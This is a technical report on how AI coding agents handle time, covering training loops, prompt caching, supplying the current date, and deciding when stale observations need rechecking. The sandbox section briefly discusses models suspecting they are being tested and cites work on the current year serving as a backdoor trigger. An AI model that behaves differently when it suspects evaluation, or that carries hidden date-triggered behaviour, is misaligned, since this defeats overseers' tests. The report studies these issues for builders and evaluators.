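# Time, waiting and asynchronous events in the training and deployment of AI agents

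## What a training episode leaves out about time

In this report, an AI agent is a large language model that uses software tools to read files, run commands and send messages, and chooses its next step based on the results. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. One complete attempt, from the first prompt to the final score, is called an episode, or rollout. In most episodes, nothing else changes while the model thinks, and the tools return results immediately or almost immediately. Outside training, a build can take half an hour, a colleague may reply the next day, and a file the agent read in the morning may have changed by noon.

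### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most agents work similarly. A program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model generates tokens (word fragments), usually starting with some reasoning, and finishes with either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists a directory. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool. A turn runs from the user's message to that closing message and can include hundreds of tool calls.

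The model computes only while it generates tokens, so it does nothing during a tool call. When the call ends, the harness, which is the program around the model, gives it the command's output as text. Unless the harness includes the duration in that text, a command that ran for twenty minutes looks the same to the model as one that took a millisecond. Codex does account for time in one place, its shell tool, which accepts a timeout in milliseconds after which the harness stops waiting for the command.

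The model also keeps nothing from one request to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resends the instructions, every earlier message and every tool result with each request. The total text sent over a long conversation therefore grows roughly with the square of its length. A prompt cache avoids most of the repeated computation. It stores the intermediate states that the model computed for the beginning of a prompt, so that a later request with exactly the same beginning can reuse them, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

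Those stored states expire. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, renewed at each use, with one hour available at a higher price. The five minutes run from the start of a request, so a response that takes four minutes to generate leaves about one minute to send the next request. OpenAI's newer models have a default minimum lifetime of 30 minutes and an option of 12 hours. At the listed prices for Claude Opus 5, rereading a history of 200,000 tokens costs $0.10 if it is still cached and $1.25 if the API must process and store it again. An expired cache therefore makes the next request more expensive and delays it by some seconds, but the agent keeps its memory because the harness still holds the history and sends the same text.

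### Two loops

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training loop and a real-time alternative in the same notation, which makes the difference easy to see. An environment has states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, and a transition function $\mathcal{T}$ that takes a state and an action and gives the next state. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, the agent produces reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$, and the history so far is $H_t$. The agent's policy $\pi$ (the model, seen as a rule for choosing what to do) works from a context $C_t$ built from that history. A hat, as in $\hat{a}_t$, marks output that may be unfinished. The real-time loop also needs an update interval $\Delta_{\mathcal{E}}$, the time between one change of the environment and the next.

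| Step | Synchronous loop | Real-time loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build $C_t$ from $H_t$ | Build $C_t$ from $H_t$ |
| 2 | Sample $r_t, a_t$ from $\pi$ and wait, however long it takes | Start sampling $\hat{r}_t, \hat{a}_t$ from $\pi$ |
| 3 | No such step | Wait for $\Delta_{\mathcal{E}}$, whatever the agent is doing |
| 4 | No such step | If $\hat{a}_t$ is ready, set $a_t = \hat{a}_t$; if not, set $a_t$ to NULL |
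| 5 | $s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$ | $s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$ |
| 6 | Add reasoning, action and new state to the history | Add reasoning so far, action and new state to the history |
| 7 | Repeat until a terminal state | Repeat until a terminal state |

NULL stands for a transition in which the agent did nothing but the environment still advanced. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on multiplayer shooter games, implements essentially the same arrangement. The game and each agent run in separate threads, and the game advances at a fixed interval whether or not an agent has finished reasoning.

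Let $\tau_t$ be the time that sampling takes at step $t$. The real-time loop applies NULL exactly when $\tau_t > \Delta_{\mathcal{E}}$. If $\Delta_{\mathcal{E}}$ is longer than the agent's slowest decision, every transition uses the action that the agent chose, and the real-time loop produces the same sequence of states as the synchronous loop. The synchronous loop is therefore a special case of the real-time loop.

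Schneider and colleagues measure the interval between steps in generated tokens, and test values from 400 to 50 in two simple games. An agent that needs 320 tokens to choose a move in Frogger, where a frog crosses a road, can move at every step when the interval is 400. At 50, its answer is ready only in the seventh interval, after the traffic has moved six times while the frog stayed in the same lane.

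In the synchronous loop, $t$ counts actions, not seconds, and $\mathcal{T}$ has no argument for duration. An agent that thinks for an hour reaches the same next state as one that thinks for a second, so a score computed from states and actions alone cannot favour either. In the real-time loop, a clock that counts tokens stops when the agent stops generating, as happens while it waits for a long build. The experiments of Schneider and colleagues are therefore about the time an agent spends thinking and have little to do with the time it spends waiting.

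In an asynchronous environment, time passes and events arrive whether or not the agent acts. A real-time environment is an asynchronous one that changes fast enough for the agent's thinking time to affect the outcome. Frogger at an interval of 50 tokens is real-time. A pull request that sits overnight is asynchronous, but for nearly all of that time it is not real-time in any useful sense.

### A pull request at 16:00

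Schneider and colleagues remark that the synchronous arrangement works well for coding, where the environment is naturally static. This is true for a private copy of a repository, but not once the agent hands its work to other machines and people, as in the following case.

A coding agent has fixed a bug and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the shared code. The project then runs continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the change. When CI passes, the agent deploys the change to a test server and asks a colleague to review it, but the colleague has gone home. The clock times below are illustrative.

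| Time | Event | Counterpart in the synchronous loop |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | The agent opens the pull request; the call returns a link within seconds | Yes: an action and its result |
| 16:00 to 16:40 | CI runs on other machines, for 8 to 40 minutes | None: the state changes without an action |
| 16:20 | Another developer merges a change into the shared code | None: what the agent read earlier is now out of date |
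| 16:40 at the latest | CI passes or fails | None: the result answers no pending call |
| 16:45 | The agent starts the deployment; the command returns before the new version is live | Partial: the command has one, the later completion has none |
| 16:55 | The agent asks for a review and ends its turn | The episode would normally end here, with a score |
| 09:12 | The reviewer replies and wants a change | None: no step restarts an agent that has stopped |

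The range for CI is realistic, if anything a little kind. Developers often call ten minutes acceptable, but only 16% of builds meet that mark in the earlier studies that *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (2026) cites. For the upper end, Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects*, examined 269,930 builds from 107 open-source projects. The longest 18% took at least 39.2 minutes each and used about 80% of all build time. About 39% of those long builds failed, so an agent that has waited forty minutes has a fair chance of having to fix something and wait again. (These are machine-learning projects, whose builds tend to run longer than others, and nearly all of the longest ones came from frameworks and infrastructure.)

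Review times vary far more. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), accepted pull requests from GitHub Copilot took a median of 17.2 hours to review, against 3.9 hours for accepted ones from people. A request opened at 16:00 and answered after 17.2 hours gets its reply at 09:12 the next day, as in the last row of the table. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same collection to measure the time until a pull request closed or merged. The medians ranged from 13.0 hours for Copilot to 0.02 for OpenAI's Codex, with Devin at 8.91 and Claude Code at 1.95. The Codex figure is a little over a minute, which is hardly enough time for a second person to read the code. The study is observational, and the agents may well have worked on different kinds of task in different kinds of project, so the medians are weak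 evidence about the agents themselves. But they show that a harness may need to wait anywhere from a minute to a whole night for the same request for review.

Even the short CI run outlasts a five-minute cache. The long run outlasts a thirty-minute cache but not a one-hour one. The night is longer than any cache lifetime that either company guarantees, so the history in the agent's first request in the morning will probably be billed at full price.

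### Why training usually stops the clock

Designers have good reasons to leave time out of training episodes. Training runs many rollouts at once on expensive processors, and slow rollouts leave hardware idle, which wasted up to 30% of processor-hours in the measurements of *TIDE* (2026). Designers therefore keep tools fast. In the synthetic environments of *AutoForge* (2025), a function call and its result are "virtually free", and the main wait on the environment's side is for another language model that plays the user. In the pipelines behind the ROLL Flash training system, which *Part II* (2025) describes, most rollouts finish within seconds and some take minutes, so a task that waited for an overnight review would not fit. Synchronous environments also make results easier to reproduce. *SimWorld* (2025), a simulator with both synchronous and asynchronous loops, recommends the synchronous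 one when an experiment must be repeatable or training needs fixed steps. Scoring is simpler too. The example environment in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) resets, accepts actions step by step, and computes its reward by running the test suite, without tracking when anything happened. Closed environments are also safer, since a rollout with real connections might send actual requests or post to the web, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns. In the training literature, "asynchronous" often means asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which rollouts and model updates proceed in parallel, though the environment inside each rollout can still be synchronous.

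### Training, harness or speed

When an agent handles time badly, then, where does the fault lie? There are three candidates, and they call for different repairs.

Training is the most obvious possible cause of agents' trouble with time. If the world stayed frozen between the model's actions in every episode, the model was never rewarded for waiting, rechecking or hurrying, and its habits will reflect that. Schneider and colleagues found direct evidence for this in a narrow setting. A small model they trained in the real-time loop kept most of its reward at speeds where a synchronously trained copy lost nearly all of it. If this explanation is right, a better harness would help only to a limited extent, because the model would not use what the harness provided.

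The harness can also be at fault, even when nothing is wrong with the model. If the harness passes on the reviewer's reply without a timestamp, and the reply itself gives no hint of the time, the prompt at 09:12 is identical to the one the model would have received at 16:56. No amount of training can enable the model to recover the missing sixteen hours from that prompt. If the harness can't start a new turn when CI finishes, the model has to keep checking or give up. Changing the harness while keeping the same model would test this explanation.

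Slow inference is the remaining possible explanation. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that hazards and opportunities arise while an agent is still reasoning, so an agent with sound judgement and correct information can still finish too late. If slow inference is the only cause, the failures should disappear as $\Delta_{\mathcal{E}}$ grows or when the same model runs on faster hardware. This plausibly explains losses in Frogger, but it is a poor explanation for failures during a forty-minute build, when the agent has far more time than it needs.

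The repairs overlap, so the causes are harder to tell apart than this suggests. Training can compensate for slow inference by teaching a model to reason more briefly under pressure, so an improvement after training does not show that training was the original problem. *ARE* (2025), Meta's paper on simulated environments for agents, notes that the benchmarks τ-bench and SWE-bench also pause the world while the agent works, so a good score on either does not help identify the cause. Following a single failure closely can reveal more. Suppose the agent in the example resumes at 09:12, makes the reviewer's change and merges it, without noticing that the shared code changed at 16:20 the day before. Slow inference did not cause that mistake. If the same agent checks the shared code once the harness tells it that a night has passed, the missing timestamp was at fault. If it is told and merges anyway,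 the training is suspect.

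## Giving the agent the current date

A missing timestamp is usually easy to fix, because the harness runs on a machine with a clock and can put the date in the prompt. The model itself has no clock, so if the prompt has no date and the model is asked for the year, it gives one that looks plausible given its training data (Pan, 2026). GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so by early 2026 its guess was likely to be a couple of years behind.

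### How far a model's knowledge reaches

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. This single date doesn't capture a lot of the variation in the data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected a version of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed several models' perplexity on all of them. Perplexity is low when a model gives a text a high probability, so the month with the lowest average shows which version of Wikipedia the model reflects best. The paper calls this month the effective cutoff.

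Models trained on a collection called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the same date as the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model fitted the 2019 versions best. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to new web crawls that contain many old pages and to duplicate filters that miss near-copies. As a result, old versions of a text can outnumber the current one.

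*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh et al., 2024) found a similar lag in models' answers. Its 20,148 questions each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022 but scored best against the answers for 2019. Adding "as of year 2022" and a few examples to the prompt improved its answers for 2022. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) helped more, raising the original score by up to 62%, even though the prompt gave no date. So Llama 2 had learned some of the newer facts but gave older ones by default.

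The same mechanism would plausibly lead a coding agent to install an outdated version of a software library, because years of tutorials for the old release outnumber a few months of pages about the new one. This is an extrapolation from the Wikipedia results, as neither study covered software libraries.

### Stating the year and using it

The models in both studies are now old. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, included newer ones from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, and measured the year in two ways. They asked each model for the current year directly. They also gave it the words "In 1960 there", with many different years in place of 1960, and compared the probabilities of the possible next verbs. The year implied by the model's grammar is then

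$$y^{*} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{future})\,\}$$

where the past forms are *was* and *were*, and *is*, *are* and *will* count as future. Across 13 models that had not yet had any fine-tuning, $y^{*}$ differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. Estimates from the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues were off by 2.71 years.

The researchers then put "The current year is ..." into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, and tried every year from 1900 to 2250. A small model they had fine-tuned with such a line stated the right year in 94.6% of cases but switched verb tense at the right year in only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and switched tense correctly in 53.3% of cases, the best tense result of any model. Bigger models were not necessarily better at stating the year. Gemma 3 27B stated it correctly in only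 29.6% of cases, while the 12B version did so in 98.6%.

Most of those years are implausible as present dates, whereas an agent's real date is normally a year or two past its cutoff. The small model did better with the nearer target of 2029, changing tense at exactly that year. That may be partly luck, because $y^{*}$ stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt contained. The study tested no frontier model and no task with tools. It does give a reason to distrust the common test of asking a model "what year is it?", since a model that answers correctly may still fail to use the date elsewhere.

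### Where to put the date

Chat products supply the current date to the model, but developers who build an agent directly on a model's API should assume they must supply it themselves. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes the instructions used in some Claude chats and says that updates to them do not apply to the API. tanaikech (2025), in *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, found that the Gemini API needed the time in its input, and a reply in the user forum thread *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date* makes the same point.

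The system prompt is the obvious place to put the current date. Anthropic put it in the opening lines of the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, but a few lines from the end of the prompt for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that the later position makes sense for caching. If a date near the top changes, the API has to process everything after it again.

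This can get expensive in an agent with a long history. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* lists a detailed timestamp in the fixed system prompt among the mistakes that broke Claude Code's caching. At the Claude Opus 5 prices given earlier, twenty requests, each with a history of 200,000 tokens, cost about $2 if the history is already cached, but $25 if a timestamp at the top changes with every request. A date without a time changes only at midnight, so it invalidates the cache at most once a day.

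Leaving the date unchanged protects the cache, but the date goes stale. Suppose the coding agent's session starts on a Monday, and the harness writes Monday's date into the system prompt. On Thursday the reviewer asks for the deployment to happen "tomorrow". The agent takes that to mean Tuesday, which was two days ago.

When the date changes during a session, harnesses usually leave the system prompt unchanged and append the new date to the conversation. Claude Code does this with a tagged reminder in the next user message or tool result. OpenAI's Codex does something similar. A February 2026 change, preserved in the history of *Agent IDE* (2026), a copy of the Codex code, adds the local date and time zone to a block of facts about the environment. The harness saves both with the session, so they are kept when a user resumes it, and treats a new date as an update to the environment. The sample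 block doesn't include the time of day, so an agent with only this block could not tell morning from evening.

Typing the date into the first message by hand is the weakest option. Vaughan (2026), in *Giving Codex CLI a Clock*, notes that it covers only the first turn and depends on the operator remembering to do it. The date is also lost when the harness replaces a long history with a summary, and it does not reach subagents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of the task.

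A timestamp on every message avoids most of this. OpenClaw's *Date and time* describes this design for an agent that people message through WhatsApp, Slack and similar services. The system prompt contains only the user's time zone, which rarely changes, and each incoming message carries its date and its time to the second. A timestamp takes perhaps twenty tokens and never changes once written, so it does not invalidate the cache. OpenClaw can also add the time elapsed since the previous message, which helps more with judging whether old facts still hold. However, an agent may work for hours on a single message, and if the harness stamps only what people write, the model gets no new time until someone writes again. Tool results should therefore have timestamps too.

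Time zones cause their own errors. At 9 p.m. in California on 4 June, it is already 5 June in UTC, the reference time that most servers use. According to Vaughan, Codex Desktop shipped with a class of bugs that came from confusing local time with UTC. Such bugs can delay an evening request to do something "tomorrow" by a day, or make a cron expression, the line that schedules a recurring job on a server, start the job at the wrong hour. OpenClaw stamps messages in the host machine's local time by default, while its tools return timestamps in UTC, so one history can contain both. Its documentation also seems to contain an error, since two versions of the same sample message read 00:19:42 PST and 00:19:42 CST, which are two hours apart. Writing the offset from UTC next to every time removes the ambiguity and takes little effort.

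An agent can also look up the time through a tool. OpenClaw has a status command that includes it, and Codex gained a clock tool in version 0.142. *Time-Aware Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that without such a tool, the agent has to guess or run the shell's `date` command, which a sandbox may block. A clock tool adds only its definition to the prompt and gives the exact time whenever the agent calls it. But each call takes an extra step, and the model has to decide to make it. A model whose training data strongly suggests that the year is 2024 may not check, so a clock tool works better alongside a date in the prompt than as a replacement for it.

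### When the model rejects the date

A model may reject the correct date even when it is told it. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model kept answering that it was 2024 and suggested that he was deliberately misleading it, as The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports from his account. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the training data ran only through 2024 and that the model had no internet connection at first. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised. It wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

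Later examples suggest that search results, or even a stated date, do not always convince a model of the current date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro produced before its answers. Asked who leads the Department of War, the model found news from 2026 and wrote that it suggested an "alternate reality or satire". Asked which language models were at the frontier, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real releases, as speculative. When another prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, the model treated this as further evidence that someone was testing it with a fictional scenario. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the faulty reasoning mostly wasted time and tokens. One user selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens. An agent that acts on such reasoning could do more harm, for instance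 by "correcting" a dependency on a real release that it believes is fictional.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. A model may well disregard a date in 2026 in the same way if its training data ends about a year earlier. The guide recommends telling the model to treat the supplied context as the only source of truth and not to use outside knowledge, but a coding agent needs outside knowledge to program.

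For Gemini 3 Flash, Google offers narrower instructions, which Tabbit reproduces. They require the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, add the reminder "Remember it is 2026 this year", and state the model's knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Google probably wrote them because the model sometimes searched for the wrong year, but they don't include an error rate. The application should fill in the year at runtime, as Tabbit notes, because a fixed reminder will be wrong from 1 January 2027.

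Anthropic has tried adding individual facts to the prompt. According to Willison, Claude 4.6's prompt stated that Donald Trump was president because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, whose knowledge reaches January 2026. Willison's excerpt from the Claude Opus 5 prompt describes events after the model's cutoff so that it does not deny them. Such notes work only for events that someone thought to include.

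The more general approach is to explain the gap between the model's knowledge and the current date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), on an Indonesian documentation page with the prompt in English, tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. The model should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it cannot check, and should suggest web search. This seems the better basis for an agent's instructions, except that an agent with search should run the search itself. Anthropic publishes only a version for some chats without web search, and no prompt for Claude Code, so its practice for agents may differ. The published prompts also come without tests of how well the wording works.

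### Clocks inside a sandbox

A training or test environment can contain several conflicting dates. Its designer may freeze the date in the prompt so that a task about "next Friday" has the same answer in every run. The shell, file timestamps, latest repository commit and web servers' security certificates may all show other dates. If the machine's clock is behind the environment's build date, some files will have timestamps in the future, and programs will reject a recently issued certificate as not yet valid.

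The evidence on what models learn from such contradictions is limited and indirect. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model saw a correct date that it did not expect, and its possible explanations included a wrongly set system clock and a test. A sandbox with files dated in the future would give it a stronger reason to suspect a test, and an evaluation is less useful if the model behaves differently because it suspects one. Van Adrichem and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adversaries used the current year as a trigger for hidden behaviour, so models can learn to act differently depending on the date.

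In one of their own experiments, they shifted every number from 1000 to 9999 in the fine-tuning data by a constant. When the shift was 200 years, the trained model gave the current year as 2223. Training episodes that all take place in the same year might therefore teach a model to treat that year as the current one. However, the experiment used fine-tuning on example texts, not reinforcement learning, and the model had only a billion parameters.

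The other result is more reassuring. The small model that followed the prompt's year in 94.6% of cases was fine-tuned with that year always set to 2023. A control model fine-tuned without the date line did so in 50.7%. Training with a fixed date therefore did not teach the model to ignore other dates, and apparently taught it to use the date in the prompt. But no file or command in that experiment contradicted the prompt. Until someone tests that case, the cautious choice is to set every clock in the sandbox from a single date.

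### A check to run

The following takes an hour or so, and needs a harness whose clock can be set for testing.

1. Print the complete request that the harness sends on the first turn and on a later one. Find the date, the time and the offset from UTC in each, and confirm that the later request still reads most of its history from the cache.
2. Set the clock to 9 p.m. in California, on a date well past the model's cutoff. Ask for the date and time of a lunch "the day after tomorrow", a prompt adapted from tanaikech's test. Repeat it about twenty times, then again without the date in the prompt. If the two sets of answers are equally good, the model is getting the date from somewhere else, and it is worth finding out where.
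3. Move the clock forward three days in the same session and ask again. Do the same after the harness has summarised the history, and once from a subagent.
4. With search switched on, ask for the newest release of a library that came out after the cutoff. Read the search queries for wrong years, and the reasoning, where the API exposes it, for words such as "hypothetical" or "simulated". Then compare the version that the agent installs with the package registry.
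5. In the sandbox, compare `date -u` with the date in the prompt and with `git log -1 --format=%cI`, which prints the time of the latest commit. On Linux, `find . -newermt now` lists files with timestamps in the future and should print nothing. Open one encrypted connection as well, if the sandbox allows it, to see whether the certificate passes.

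## Deciding when an old observation must be checked again

An agent that knows the date still has to decide which of its earlier findings to trust. Tool results stay in its history word for word, whatever has happened since. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define the problem precisely. An observation $o_i$, which the agent got by reading a resource $R$ at step $i$, is stale at a later step $j$ if it is still in the context $C^j$ but no longer matches what a new reading would return:

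$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \;\land\; o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

In their example, an agent reads in a configuration file that a shop ships orders of 100 or more for free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent still tells a customer that an order of 60 does not qualify. In the pull request example, another developer merged a change at 16:20, which made what the agent had read of the shared code out of date.

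The agent can't test the second half of the definition without reading $R$ again, which is the call it is trying to avoid, so it has to estimate whether that half holds.

### A rule for rechecking

Let $p$ be the probability that the fact has changed since the last look, $L$ the loss from acting on the old value, and $c$ the cost of looking again. The agent should recheck when

$$p \cdot L > c$$

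A tool call adds one more request to the model. With a history of 200,000 tokens, that request costs about 10 cents at the Claude Opus 5 prices given earlier and takes a few seconds. A check after a night's wait adds the same cost, because the first request in the morning renews the expired cache whether or not the agent checks anything.

If changes arrive at random, on average once every $T$, the probability of at least one change within time $t$ is $p = 1 - e^{-t/T}$. When $c$ is much smaller than $L$, the rule switches from reusing the observation to rechecking it at about $t = Tc/L$.

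The table applies the rule with a call cost of 0.10 dollars. The losses and rates are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Loss if wrong (dollars) | After five minutes | After a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI is still running, seen ten minutes into a run of 8 to 40 minutes | 2 | 1/6 × 2 = 0.33: check | 100% × 2 = 2: check |
| Version on the test server, which changes once a day on average | 20 | 0.35% × 20 = 0.07: reuse | 63% × 20 = 12.6: check |
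| Share price, for an order worth 10,000 dollars | 5 after five minutes, 100 after a day | about 100% × 5 = 5: check | about 100% × 100 = 100: check |

For the test server, checking again becomes worthwhile after about seven minutes. If acting on the wrong version would cost 1,000 dollars, it becomes worthwhile after nine seconds, so in practice the agent should check immediately before acting. The share price, by contrast, has almost certainly changed after five minutes, but a user who only wants a rough idea of it loses nothing by using the old figure. On a Saturday, when the exchange is closed, the price from five minutes ago is still current.

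Whether an observation needs rechecking also depends on exactly what the agent takes it to mean. "CI passed for this commit" remains true indefinitely, but "This change works with the shared code" may have stopped being true at 16:20.

### How models make the decision

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models choose between reusing an old result and making a new tool call as people would. Its dataset, TicToc, has 76 scenarios. Some involve facts that rarely change, such as an airline's baggage rules, and others involve facts that change more often, such as hotel availability or a stock market order book. The researchers wrote four example conversations for each scenario, and GPT-4o generated more from them. In some conversations, the user asks about one item from a list that the agent has already fetched. In others, the user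 repeats a booking request that failed earlier. GPT-4.1 and then human readers removed faulty conversations, leaving 1,864.

Every conversation ends with a request that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result. Each message has a timestamp, and each conversation has three versions that differ only in the gap before the last message. The gaps average three minutes, three days and three months for facts that change slowly, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for those that change fastest.

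At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions. They chose between answering directly and calling the tool, or said which way they leaned. A longer gap can only make a fact less reliable, so the researchers discarded submissions from annotators who repeatedly wanted a tool call after a short gap but not after a longer one. They kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference (1,112 for a tool call and 1,904 for a direct answer), so the test leaves out the 46% of cases where people hesitated or disagreed. The paper's description of the cut-offs contradicts its scoring scale, apparently by mistake.

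The main score averages how often a model calls a tool when people wanted a call and how often it answers directly when people wanted a direct answer. Guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation are identical, so the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%. With timestamps, OpenAI's models and some larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%.

OpenAI's and Qwen's models mostly answered from the old result, which the paper calls over-reliance on context. Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B showed under-reliance, calling a tool almost every time, even for facts that don't change. Adding timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people thought a new call was needed.

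Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They may be using the number of turns to estimate how old an observation is. That would be a poor guide for a coding agent, which can make two hundred tool calls in ten minutes and then receive a single message sixteen hours later.

Most models did not improve when the prompt also stated the length of the gap, as in "2 minutes passed", much as OpenClaw can. The few that did improve gained between one and four percentage points. The Qwen3 models' reasoning contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases, so it mostly did not take the time into account. A general reminder in the system prompt that the environment may change had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for different gaps substantially improved the results of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but hardly helped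 most others.

Training worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, in this case a tool call and a direct answer. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - |S - 1.5|\right)\right]$$

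where $x$ is the conversation, $y_w$ the response that people preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. The function $\sigma$ squeezes its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far training may move the model from the original. $S$ is the annotators' average score, from 0 for a direct answer to 3 for a tool call. The last term therefore demands a wider separation between the two responses when people agreed more strongly.

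After a single training pass through 50 of the scenarios, all five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, improved greatly on the other 26. This supports the view that the problem comes from training, at least for small models. However, the labels record what people preferred, not whether the fact had changed or how much harm a mistake would have done, so a model could match them perfectly and still apply the recheck rule badly where mistakes are unusually harmful.

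The models in TicToc are now old. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on a related problem. In one of its conversations, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The agents reliably called a clock tool, but several told the user to fast for the check-up even after noting in their reasoning that it had passed. Putting the date in the prompt reduced this error. The error disappeared when the harness stated the current date, the appointment's date and that the appointment had passed.

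This contrasts with TicToc, though the tasks and models differ. "Two minutes passed" leaves the model to work out what the gap means, whereas "the date has passed" states it directly. For the pull request, a harness would probably help more by reporting that the shared branch has three new commits than by reporting that sixteen hours have gone by. But it should not report more than the record supports. Once the agents stopped treating the appointment as upcoming, they often assumed that the user had attended it, which nothing in the record showed.

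### Elapsed time outside the prompt

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, gave a model the elapsed time without writing it in the prompt. Their system converts the elapsed seconds $\tau$ into 31 numbers: a sine and a cosine at each of 15 time scales, plus a logarithm. It uses them to adjust the model's internal state $h$ at many points in the network:

$$h' = h + \alpha \odot \left(\gamma(\tau) \odot h + \beta(\tau)\right)$$

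The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of the 31 numbers, and $\alpha$ is a learned gate that starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. Training left the base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, frozen and changed only these added parts and a small adapter (a set of extra weights), together 0.3% of the parameters.

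In each test item, the prompt describes a situation, such as a cache entry with a fixed lifetime, and the model picks one of four actions. For the cache, the correct action is to reuse the entry while $\tau$ is below its lifetime and refresh it afterwards. This is the simplest case of the recheck rule, in which $p$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a known time. Other items involve background jobs, deadlines, idle sessions, usage quotas, or a combination of these.

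| Model and source of the time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden channel, correct time | 93% |
| Hidden channel set to zero | 55% |
| Hidden channel with another item's time | 33% |
| Adapter trained with the time written in the prompt | 99% |
| Original model, time written in the prompt | 37% |
| Original model, no time | 37% |

When the hidden time came from another item and the action that would have been right at that time was among the choices, the model chose it in about nine in ten answers. So the model uses the channel, and it will also follow a faulty clock. It transferred poorly to tasks with only a quota, where its accuracy was 51%. Training had included quotas only in combination with other constraints.

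Most agents don't need such a channel. Ordinary text worked better after training, and the few lines of code that define the correct answers are always right. *ChronoState* itself recommends code for simple expiry checks. The test is also synthetic, with no tools to call and no consequences for actions. The most useful result for someone building an agent may be that a written timestamp did not help a model that had not been trained to use it, as the last two rows of the table show. That fits the TicToc results, although a three-billion-parameter model from an older generation is weak evidence about current models.

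### When the agent has the newer fact and ignores it

Rechecking doesn't help if the agent then gives the old observation more weight than the new one. Coding agents do this with instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, where developers record a project's conventions. For example, a team may switch from `print` to a logging library and forget to update the file. An agent that reads the new code may still follow the file and use `print`.

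For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project, and a script classified the conventions in the new code. In the 160 runs without any remedy, 90.1% of the choices followed the instruction file and 4.2% followed the existing code.

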